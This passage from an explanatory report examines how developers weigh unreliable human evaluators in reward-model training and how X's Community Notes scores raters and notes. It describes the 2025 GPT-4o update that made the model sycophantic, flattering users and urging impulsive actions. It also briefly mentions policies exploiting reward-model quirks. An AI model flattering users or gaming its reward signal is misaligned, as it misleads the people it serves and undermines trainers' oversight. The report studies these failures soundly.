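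Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback worked in the later experiments by Ye and Benton, but it would probably not work if the policy had learned to persuade people that its wrong answers were right, because those people would keep approving them. In their experiments, an AI model stood in for the expert and its judgements defined quality, so its feedback was correct by definition.

### Filtering labels and people

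Developers often remove doubtful judgements before training, so they need a way to identify them. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) applied a committee of eight reward models, all of which had scored well on a public benchmark, to Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. All eight models agreed with the human label in 37% of comparisons, between four and seven agreed in another 37%, and between one and three agreed in 19%. In the other 7%, every model scored the answer that the person had rejected higher.

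Some of these labels are clearly mistakes. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the answer labelled as better suggested asking the dog what it needed. The rejected answer suggested a dog bed and toys.

To find out why labels were unreliable, three new evaluators judged 40 comparisons from each of the four groups and explained their choices. They could also say that both answers were good or both were bad, an option the original workers didn't have. The table gives the reasons for two kinds of problem. The middle column covers comparisons in which all eight models and most of the new evaluators disagreed with the original label, and the last column covers comparisons on which the new evaluators disagreed with one another.

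| Reason | Label opposed by models and new evaluators | New evaluators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake in the original label | 64% | 2% |
| Question depends on personal taste | 6% | 28% |
| People valued different qualities | 6% | 29% |
| People set different standards for the same quality | 6% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 0% |
| Both answers wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 4% |

The sample is small, with at most 40 comparisons in the middle column, but the two columns differ greatly. Almost all of the new evaluators' disagreement came from differences in taste and standards rather than mistakes.

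Yeh and colleagues used these findings to clean the whole dataset automatically. They reversed every label that all eight models opposed. They also removed the harmlessness comparisons in which only one to three models agreed with the label, because in many of these both answers were bad. These comparisons make up about 8% of the data. They deliberately kept the rest, including comparisons that depend on taste. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data to be as good as or better than one trained on the original data 77% of the time.

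That test is somewhat circular, because the cleaning moved the labels towards the judgements of eight reward models and another AI model then rated the result favourably. Accuracy at predicting the labels also rose from 72% to 83% after cleaning, but the two models were apparently tested on different data, and the second test set had been cleaned in the same way. If the eight reward models all favour longer answers, the procedure will reverse some correct human labels and add that bias to the data.

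Filtering by agreement between people can be just as misleading. Wang and colleagues asked evaluators to score each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They kept the three most similar scores for each pair, then discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. This raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.843. Also discarding the pairs whose average score rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

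Wang and colleagues take the rise in agreement as a sign of good reliability, but choosing the scores that agree guarantees higher agreement. If five people scored a pair at random, at least three would favour the same answer, and three scores on the same side are never more than two points apart. The filter would therefore keep every such pair. The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on the filtered data did very well on a public benchmark, which is better evidence of quality than the rise in agreement.

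Another problem with removing evaluators entirely is that it can change the overall judgement. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the less consistent evaluators, nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts on harm changed and the average rating rose. They describe answers as ranging from responses with no opinion behind them to genuine preferences, and argue that developers should determine where each response falls before combining it with others.

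Consistency alone can't show that an evaluator is reliable. Someone who gives every prompt the highest harm rating is perfectly consistent, but their ratings give the developer no useful information. The shift towards higher ratings after filtering might mean that inconsistent people had added noise that hid real harm, or that the filter selected people with a stricter view. Ghafouri and colleagues show that the choice of evaluators affects the ratings, but without known answers about harm, their data can't show which verdicts were right. A chatbot trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more requests.

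### Mistakes and minority values

Critics of filtering object that it can exclude minorities whose judgements are sound. A trust parameter carries the same risk, and it can also discount a minority's answers to questions on which they are as reliable as everyone else. Suppose half of all comparisons are about facts and half are about taste. Every evaluator is right about the facts 80% of the time. On taste, most evaluators choose the popular answer 90% of the time, and a minority choose it only 10% of the time.

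| | Majority evaluator | Minority evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Right about facts | 80% | 80% |
| Chooses the popular answer on taste | 90% | 10% |
| Apparent accuracy overall | 85% | 45% |
| Weight by log odds | 1.73 | −0.20 |

A learner that treats the popular answer as the truth on matters of taste, and estimates a single reliability for each person, would count minority evaluators' votes as weak evidence for the opposite answer. It would do this even on factual questions, where they are exactly as accurate as everyone else, so the reward model would lose their knowledge as well as their tastes.

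The study by Yeh and colleagues suggests that this is a practical concern, since differences in taste and standards explained 94% of the disagreement among its three evaluators. However, those evaluators worked carefully and had to explain their choices. Carelessness would probably explain more of the disagreement in a large pool of paid workers. Still, Zhang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about the datasets they studied.

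RGPO weights individual comparisons, not just evaluators. Huang and colleagues report that comparisons about objective facts tended to get high weights, while those about creative writing and personal advice often got low ones. For example, all four evaluators agreed on which explanation of the Sierpinski triangle, a geometric pattern, was better, but they disagreed about the answers to a question on keeping food warm.

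There is a reasonable case for giving less weight to comparisons where people disagree because they want different things. One reward model can't satisfy them all, and forcing it to choose a winner teaches it a preference that many don't share. But reducing the weight isn't neutral either. The policy still has to answer the question about keeping food warm, and with little feedback it will answer much as it did before training. The minority gets no more influence than it would under a majority vote.

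Collecting different information would help more than adjusting the weights afterwards. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting evaluators mark both answers as bad, so that nobody has to choose at random between two harmful suggestions. They also suggest asking evaluators to recheck their choice when all the reward models score the other answer higher, and assigning extra evaluators to comparisons on which the models are split. Rechecking lets an evaluator with unusual values confirm a choice that an automatic filter would reverse.

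### Control questions that evaluators can recognise

Developers can also try to improve evaluators instead of discounting them. Crowd-work platforms normally measure reliability by hiding control questions among the ordinary ones, so that a worker's score reflects their usual care. Workers learn whether they were right after answering visible control questions, which are meant to improve their reliability.

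Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in a photograph. Some photographs contained as many as 14 faces, and accuracy fell as the number of faces grew. The researchers tried five standard remedies. They paid more for harder images, offered bonuses after the task, split the task into parts, had workers improve one another's results, and added visible control questions. Only the control questions improved quality.

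Testing workers both before they started and regularly during the work kept quality higher than doing only one. Tying consequences such as warnings and bonuses to the results raised it further. The final design, which also adjusted how often each worker was tested, improved the accuracy of the boxes by 7.5% over a version without control questions and by 5.7% over one with basic visible control questions.

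Hettiachchi and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on tasks including sentiment analysis and spam detection, in which training with feedback improved performance by about 5% and cut working time by about 40%. All these tasks have answers that a developer can check, so the gains may not carry over to comparisons between chatbot answers, which often have no checkable answer.

Feedback also makes reliability harder to estimate. If an evaluator improves during the work, a trust value that averages all their votes will be too high for the early votes and too low for the later ones. A developer could estimate trust separately for different periods, but each estimate would then use fewer votes.

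A subtler risk is that visible control questions teach evaluators the developer's opinions. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that the examples chosen for feedback can introduce bias. Learning the developer's answers makes workers more accurate at locating a face, but it may only make them more alike when they judge which of two pieces of advice is better. If most of the control questions happen to reward longer answers, for example, evaluators with different habits will learn to prefer length. They will then agree more often, and a learned reward model will rate them as more reliable.

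## How deployed systems decide whose judgement counts

Developers who have published their methods mostly deal with unreliable evaluators before training starts, by deciding whom to hire and whom to keep. They usually compare a worker's choices with those of their own researchers. Once a worker passes, their votes count the same as anyone else's in training the reward model. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on the social network X, instead uses the same ratings to estimate characteristics of the raters and the notes together.

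### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes one of OpenAI's first attempts to train language models on human choices. Workers picked the best of four summaries of a news article or a Reddit post. Scale, the company that supplied the workers, used benchmark items to estimate how reliable each worker was, but the reward model did not include these estimates. When researchers and workers each picked the best of four texts, they agreed 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 38% of the time on a separate task about positive sentiment, compared with 25% expected by chance.

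The resulting summarisation models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. In a test where three workers voted on each text, the majority preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers had told workers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but hadn't mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. They also suspected that some workers mainly checked for copying because it is quick. Scale was also slow to identify poor workers, so some of their votes might already have trained the reward model.

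In the same project, a programming error flipped the sign of the reward. It also flipped the sign of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the model still wrote fluent text. The workers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The workers' ratings were correct, but training rewarded the model for low ratings. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any worker halt a run that was going wrong.

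Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarisation with much closer supervision. They used their own judgement as the standard for a good summary, and hired workers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. New workers went through paid training, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed. After that, 10–20% of each worker's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could calculate agreement rates, discuss disagreements with workers and dismiss the weakest. Workers also wrote down their interpretation of each summary before reading the original post, because a reader who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous.

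On one set of comparisons, the workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement with researchers is not the same as accuracy, because researchers also make mistakes. If the researchers are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, their 73% agreement implies that each is right about 84% of the time. A worker who never made a mistake would then match them only 84% of the time. By the same calculation, the workers' 77% agreement implies an accuracy of about 90%, higher than the researchers' own. The margins of error are wide enough to erase that difference, but the workers were clearly not much worse than the researchers.

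In Stiennon and colleagues' study, workers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone were right 83% of the time and made independent mistakes, that agreement would rise to 78%, so much of the disagreement looks like random error. The team still collected only one vote on most comparisons, because they preferred to cover more pairs.

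They also tried removing votes that workers had cast with low confidence, which made the reward model less accurate, and removing workers with poor agreement rates, which didn't help. Even a vote that is only slightly better than chance carries some information. Giving such votes a small weight would keep that information, but they don't report trying this. They did estimate something like a trust value for each worker, which was the confidence level above which that worker's votes should match the researchers' 80% of the time. They used these thresholds to clean the data for choosing between finished reward models, but trained the models on the uncleaned votes.

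For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and screened them more broadly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic or political;
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of answers;
- the quality of the candidate's own replies to sensitive requests;
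- the candidate's account of which topics and cultural groups they could judge.

The cutoffs were 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but the researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice subjectively.

The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. This comparison gives no sign that screening raised agreement, but it doesn't show that screening failed, because the test selected people who were alert to harmful content, which need not make them more consistent. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 by a wide margin, so the improvement didn't depend on the tastes of the people who trained it.

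OpenAI also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. A reward model predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would, and its accuracy fell only slightly for new people from the same pool.

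The contractors' instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while they produced training data to doing the reverse in the final evaluation. Someone who followed both sets of instructions perfectly could choose different answers to the same question in the two periods. A learner that pooled the periods to estimate one trust value per person would lower that person's value for following instructions.

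Anthropic chose evaluators by the quality of their writing. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that about 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the chatbot and kept the workers whose messages were sophisticated and varied, because they thought good writers would also be good judges. They hoped that a larger, more diverse set of judgements would be about as useful as a smaller, intensively checked one.

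The researchers later found that their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. Their largest reward model, trained on the workers' votes, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. This would be expected if many of the workers' mistakes were random, though the comparison covered only about 320 pairs.

Other mistakes were systematic. Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. On a separate test written by people, the reward model was confidently wrong in three cases, each time preferring a thorough, polished answer with misleading content to one that admitted ignorance.

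Anthropic also split its comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores matched at first, but as training went on the second model's scores fell below the first's, a sign that the policies were exploiting peculiarities of the model they trained against. The researchers call the test inconclusive because both models may fail in the same way.

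Anthropic weighted every comparison equally when training its reward model, after dropping those in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and training averaged the comparisons within each ranking, so a ranking of nine answers had the same total weight as a ranking of four. In both systems, a person's influence grew with the amount of work they did, regardless of its quality.

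### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The evaluators included ordinary users, whom nobody had screened or trained.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's answers during training, and that their relative weights shape its behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened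 its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine like this. Suppose the primary signal puts an honest answer one point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the total 0.4 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three. Suppose also that the policy starts out giving both answers equally often and that β, the strength of training, is 3. Training with one change would then make the honest answer about six times as common as the flattering one, while training with all three would make the flattering answer about 1.8 times as common as the honest one.

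OpenAI's checks before releasing the update included automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experienced staff and a trial with a small number of users. The automated evaluations and the trial both looked good. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although most of their concern was about tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

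The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it asked the same kind of people whose approval had helped cause it. The expert testers were more like evaluator 3 in the earlier example about length, a minority whose errors had different causes from everyone else's, and the majority's judgement prevailed over theirs. Estimating a trust value for each user would probably not have helped either, because many users like agreeable answers, and that shared preference would look like reliability.

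The episode is limited evidence about untrained evaluators. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report a version that differed only in the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown. Nor does the episode show that hired workers would have done better. In the preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the tilt towards agreeable answers was slightly larger among Anthropic's paid workers than among the public users of Chatbot Arena. User feedback was also among the signals that OpenAI monitored in the two days after release, when it concluded that something was wrong. Users may approve of individual flattering answers and still dislike a model that flatters them constantly. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

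OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when trials with users look good. The second promise lets a few trained judges overrule favourable user trials, though no formula expresses this priority.

Neither the four papers from 2019 to 2022 nor OpenAI's longer 2025 account describes a reward model that learns how reliable each evaluator is, though developers may use one without publishing it. The older papers give agreement rates and hiring criteria in detail. The 2025 account names the kinds of reward signal but doesn't give their weights, the number of hired evaluators or how often they agree. The closest these documents come to a controlled comparison is the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, which tested only the effect of excluding workers from a group that had already passed a screening.

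### Scoring raters and notes together on X

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts that may mislead, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can study the whole process from individual ratings to the result.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, set out the formula. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the trust parameter, it is:

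rating = m + g + q + v·s + noise

Here m is the average level of all ratings, g is how generous or harsh this rater usually is, and q is the note's quality, which X wants to estimate. The last term multiplies v, the rater's position on a viewpoint scale, by s, the note's position on the same scale. The product is positive when the note suits the rater's side and negative when it doesn't.

The algorithm is given no information about anyone's politics. It finds the quality and viewpoint values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is heavier on quality than on viewpoint, so when either could explain a pattern of ratings, the algorithm mostly attributes it to viewpoint.

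Suppose two notes each receive 100 ratings, 80 from raters with v = 1 and 20 from raters with v = −1. A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, the average level m is 0.5 and nobody is unusually generous. Leaving out the penalties, the average rating from the larger side is 0.5 + q + s, and from the smaller side it is 0.5 + q − s. Adding the two averages cancels s:

q = (larger side's average + smaller side's average) / 2 − 0.5

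| | Helpful ratings, larger side | Helpful ratings, smaller side | Helpful overall | Quality q | Note's viewpoint s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note Q | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 0.375 | −0.125 |

A majority vote couldn't distinguish note P from note Q. The formula gives P no credit because viewpoint explains all its ratings, but it gives Q a high score because both sides found it helpful. X shows a note as helpful only if its quality score is high enough, so in practice a note needs support from people who usually disagree. In this example, the 20 raters on the smaller side have as much influence as the 80 on the larger side.

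Reversing the sign of every v and s changes nothing, but this ambiguity is harmless here because X doesn't need to know which side is which. The sign of q is fixed because the formula adds the same q to every rater's rating, which assumes that nobody rates in reverse. The formula would still treat a mistake shared by both sides as quality.

The viewpoint term could also protect the minority evaluators in the previous section, whose tastes made them look unreliable about facts, if a single scale can describe the differences in taste. But X can leave a disputed note unpublished, whereas a chatbot usually has to give some answer to a question that divides people.

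### How a rater's record feeds back

X's Community Notes scores each rater by how well their past ratings matched the status that the notes eventually received. According to its documentation as of 2024, the algorithm scores the notes, uses the results to score the raters, and then scores the notes again, counting only raters with at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66. Raters who pass this filter count equally once the algorithm has adjusted for their viewpoint. A rating normally counts towards a rater's score only if they gave it before the note received its first definite status, which stops people from improving their score by agreeing with a result they can already see.

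This resembles the alternation in Dawid and Skene's method, with two differences. The filter either includes or excludes a rater, while Dawid and Skene's method gives graded weights. And the result a rater has to match already takes viewpoint into account, so raters gain nothing by loyally supporting their own side's notes when the other side doesn't support them. The process is still circular, because raters keep their votes by agreeing with results that earlier raters produced. A rater who is right when both sides are wrong loses influence.

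Goyal and colleagues propose learning each rater's influence instead of treating all raters equally. They multiply a note's quality q by a parameter ρ for each rater, just as the trust parameter multiplies a reward. Suppose three raters' ratings of a note are 0.45, 0.45 and −0.6 after the algorithm removes generosity and viewpoint. With equal influence and no penalties, the note's quality is their average, 0.1. If the first two raters have ρ = 1.5 and the third has ρ = 0, the best-fitting quality is 0.3, and the third rating has no effect.

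This model was fitted to 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard formula to reach the same accuracy. These notes have no known correct answers, so accuracy here means closeness to the estimate that a very large number of ratings would give, which could itself be wrong.

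When Goyal and colleagues split the data in half, raters' ρ values were similar in both halves, so ρ measures a stable trait. That trait could be good judgement or a habit that raters on both sides share, such as approving of long notes. In artificial data where the right answers were known, a randomly chosen good rater had a higher ρ than a randomly chosen bad one more than 94% of the time, but as in any simulation, the researchers had programmed the raters. The model also requires ρ to be zero or more, so it can ignore a rater whose judgements are consistently backwards but can't use their ratings.

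Goyal and colleagues also criticise methods that trust raters for being predictable, because a loyal partisan is highly predictable.

### How well Community Notes works

Independent research supports the idea behind the system more than it supports the system's coverage. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people identified misinformation about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. Other studies they cite found that people on both sides trusted the notes more than the platform's own labels, and that posts got less engagement once a note appeared.

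Many helpful notes may never appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated raters and notes and found that it suppressed a substantial fraction of helpful notes and was highly sensitive to raters' biases. The size of these errors depends on how the simulated raters behave, so the result doesn't show what share of real notes X wrongly withholds. In the example, Note P could be entirely accurate and still score zero because one side dislikes what it says.

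Notes also appear late. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported that notes appeared too slowly and that X had announced a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025 after similar criticism. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that notes often appear only after a false post has stopped spreading. Requiring agreement between opposing sides makes each published note more credible, but it delays publication until enough people from both sides have rated the note.

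YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since started similar programmes. Meta states a version of the same rule in *Community Notes*, that people who disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful. Its entry requirements concern the account, such as a minimum age of six months and a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. These make it harder to join with fake accounts, but they don't test anyone's judgement.

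### Raters who learn the rules

A learner that estimates trust from past behaviour assumes that people will keep behaving the same way, but they have a reason to change once their influence or income depends on the estimate. A worker who must match the researchers' choices to stay employed will learn to predict those choices, which may or may not improve the worker's judgement. Minimum speed requirements can reward shortcuts like the one OpenAI suspected in 2019.

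On X, a high enough rater score brings influence over what millions of people see. If that score were the share of a rater's ratings that matched the final result, someone with 20 honest ratings on uncontroversial notes could add ten dishonest ones and still score 20 out of 30, or 0.667, just above the cutoff. If a group changed a note's status, its dishonest ratings would count as correct. Goyal and colleagues found that their ρ values greatly reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks, but their theoretical argument covers only naive attacks. An attacker who first earned a high ρ would have more influence than under the standard formula.

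New accounts are another weak point. The penalty on large values keeps a newcomer's estimated viewpoint near zero until they have rated enough notes. The formula therefore treats newcomers as neutral, and neutral raters affect a note's quality most. If 50 such accounts rated note P helpful and their viewpoints stayed at zero, the note's quality would rise from 0 to about 0.22. Accounts must first build a record of ten ratings and a good score, which slows this attack.

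Publishing the algorithm helped outside researchers find these weaknesses, but it also lets an organised group calculate how many accounts and ratings it would need to exploit them. Hiding the algorithm would make that calculation harder, but outsiders could no longer check whose judgement the system counts.
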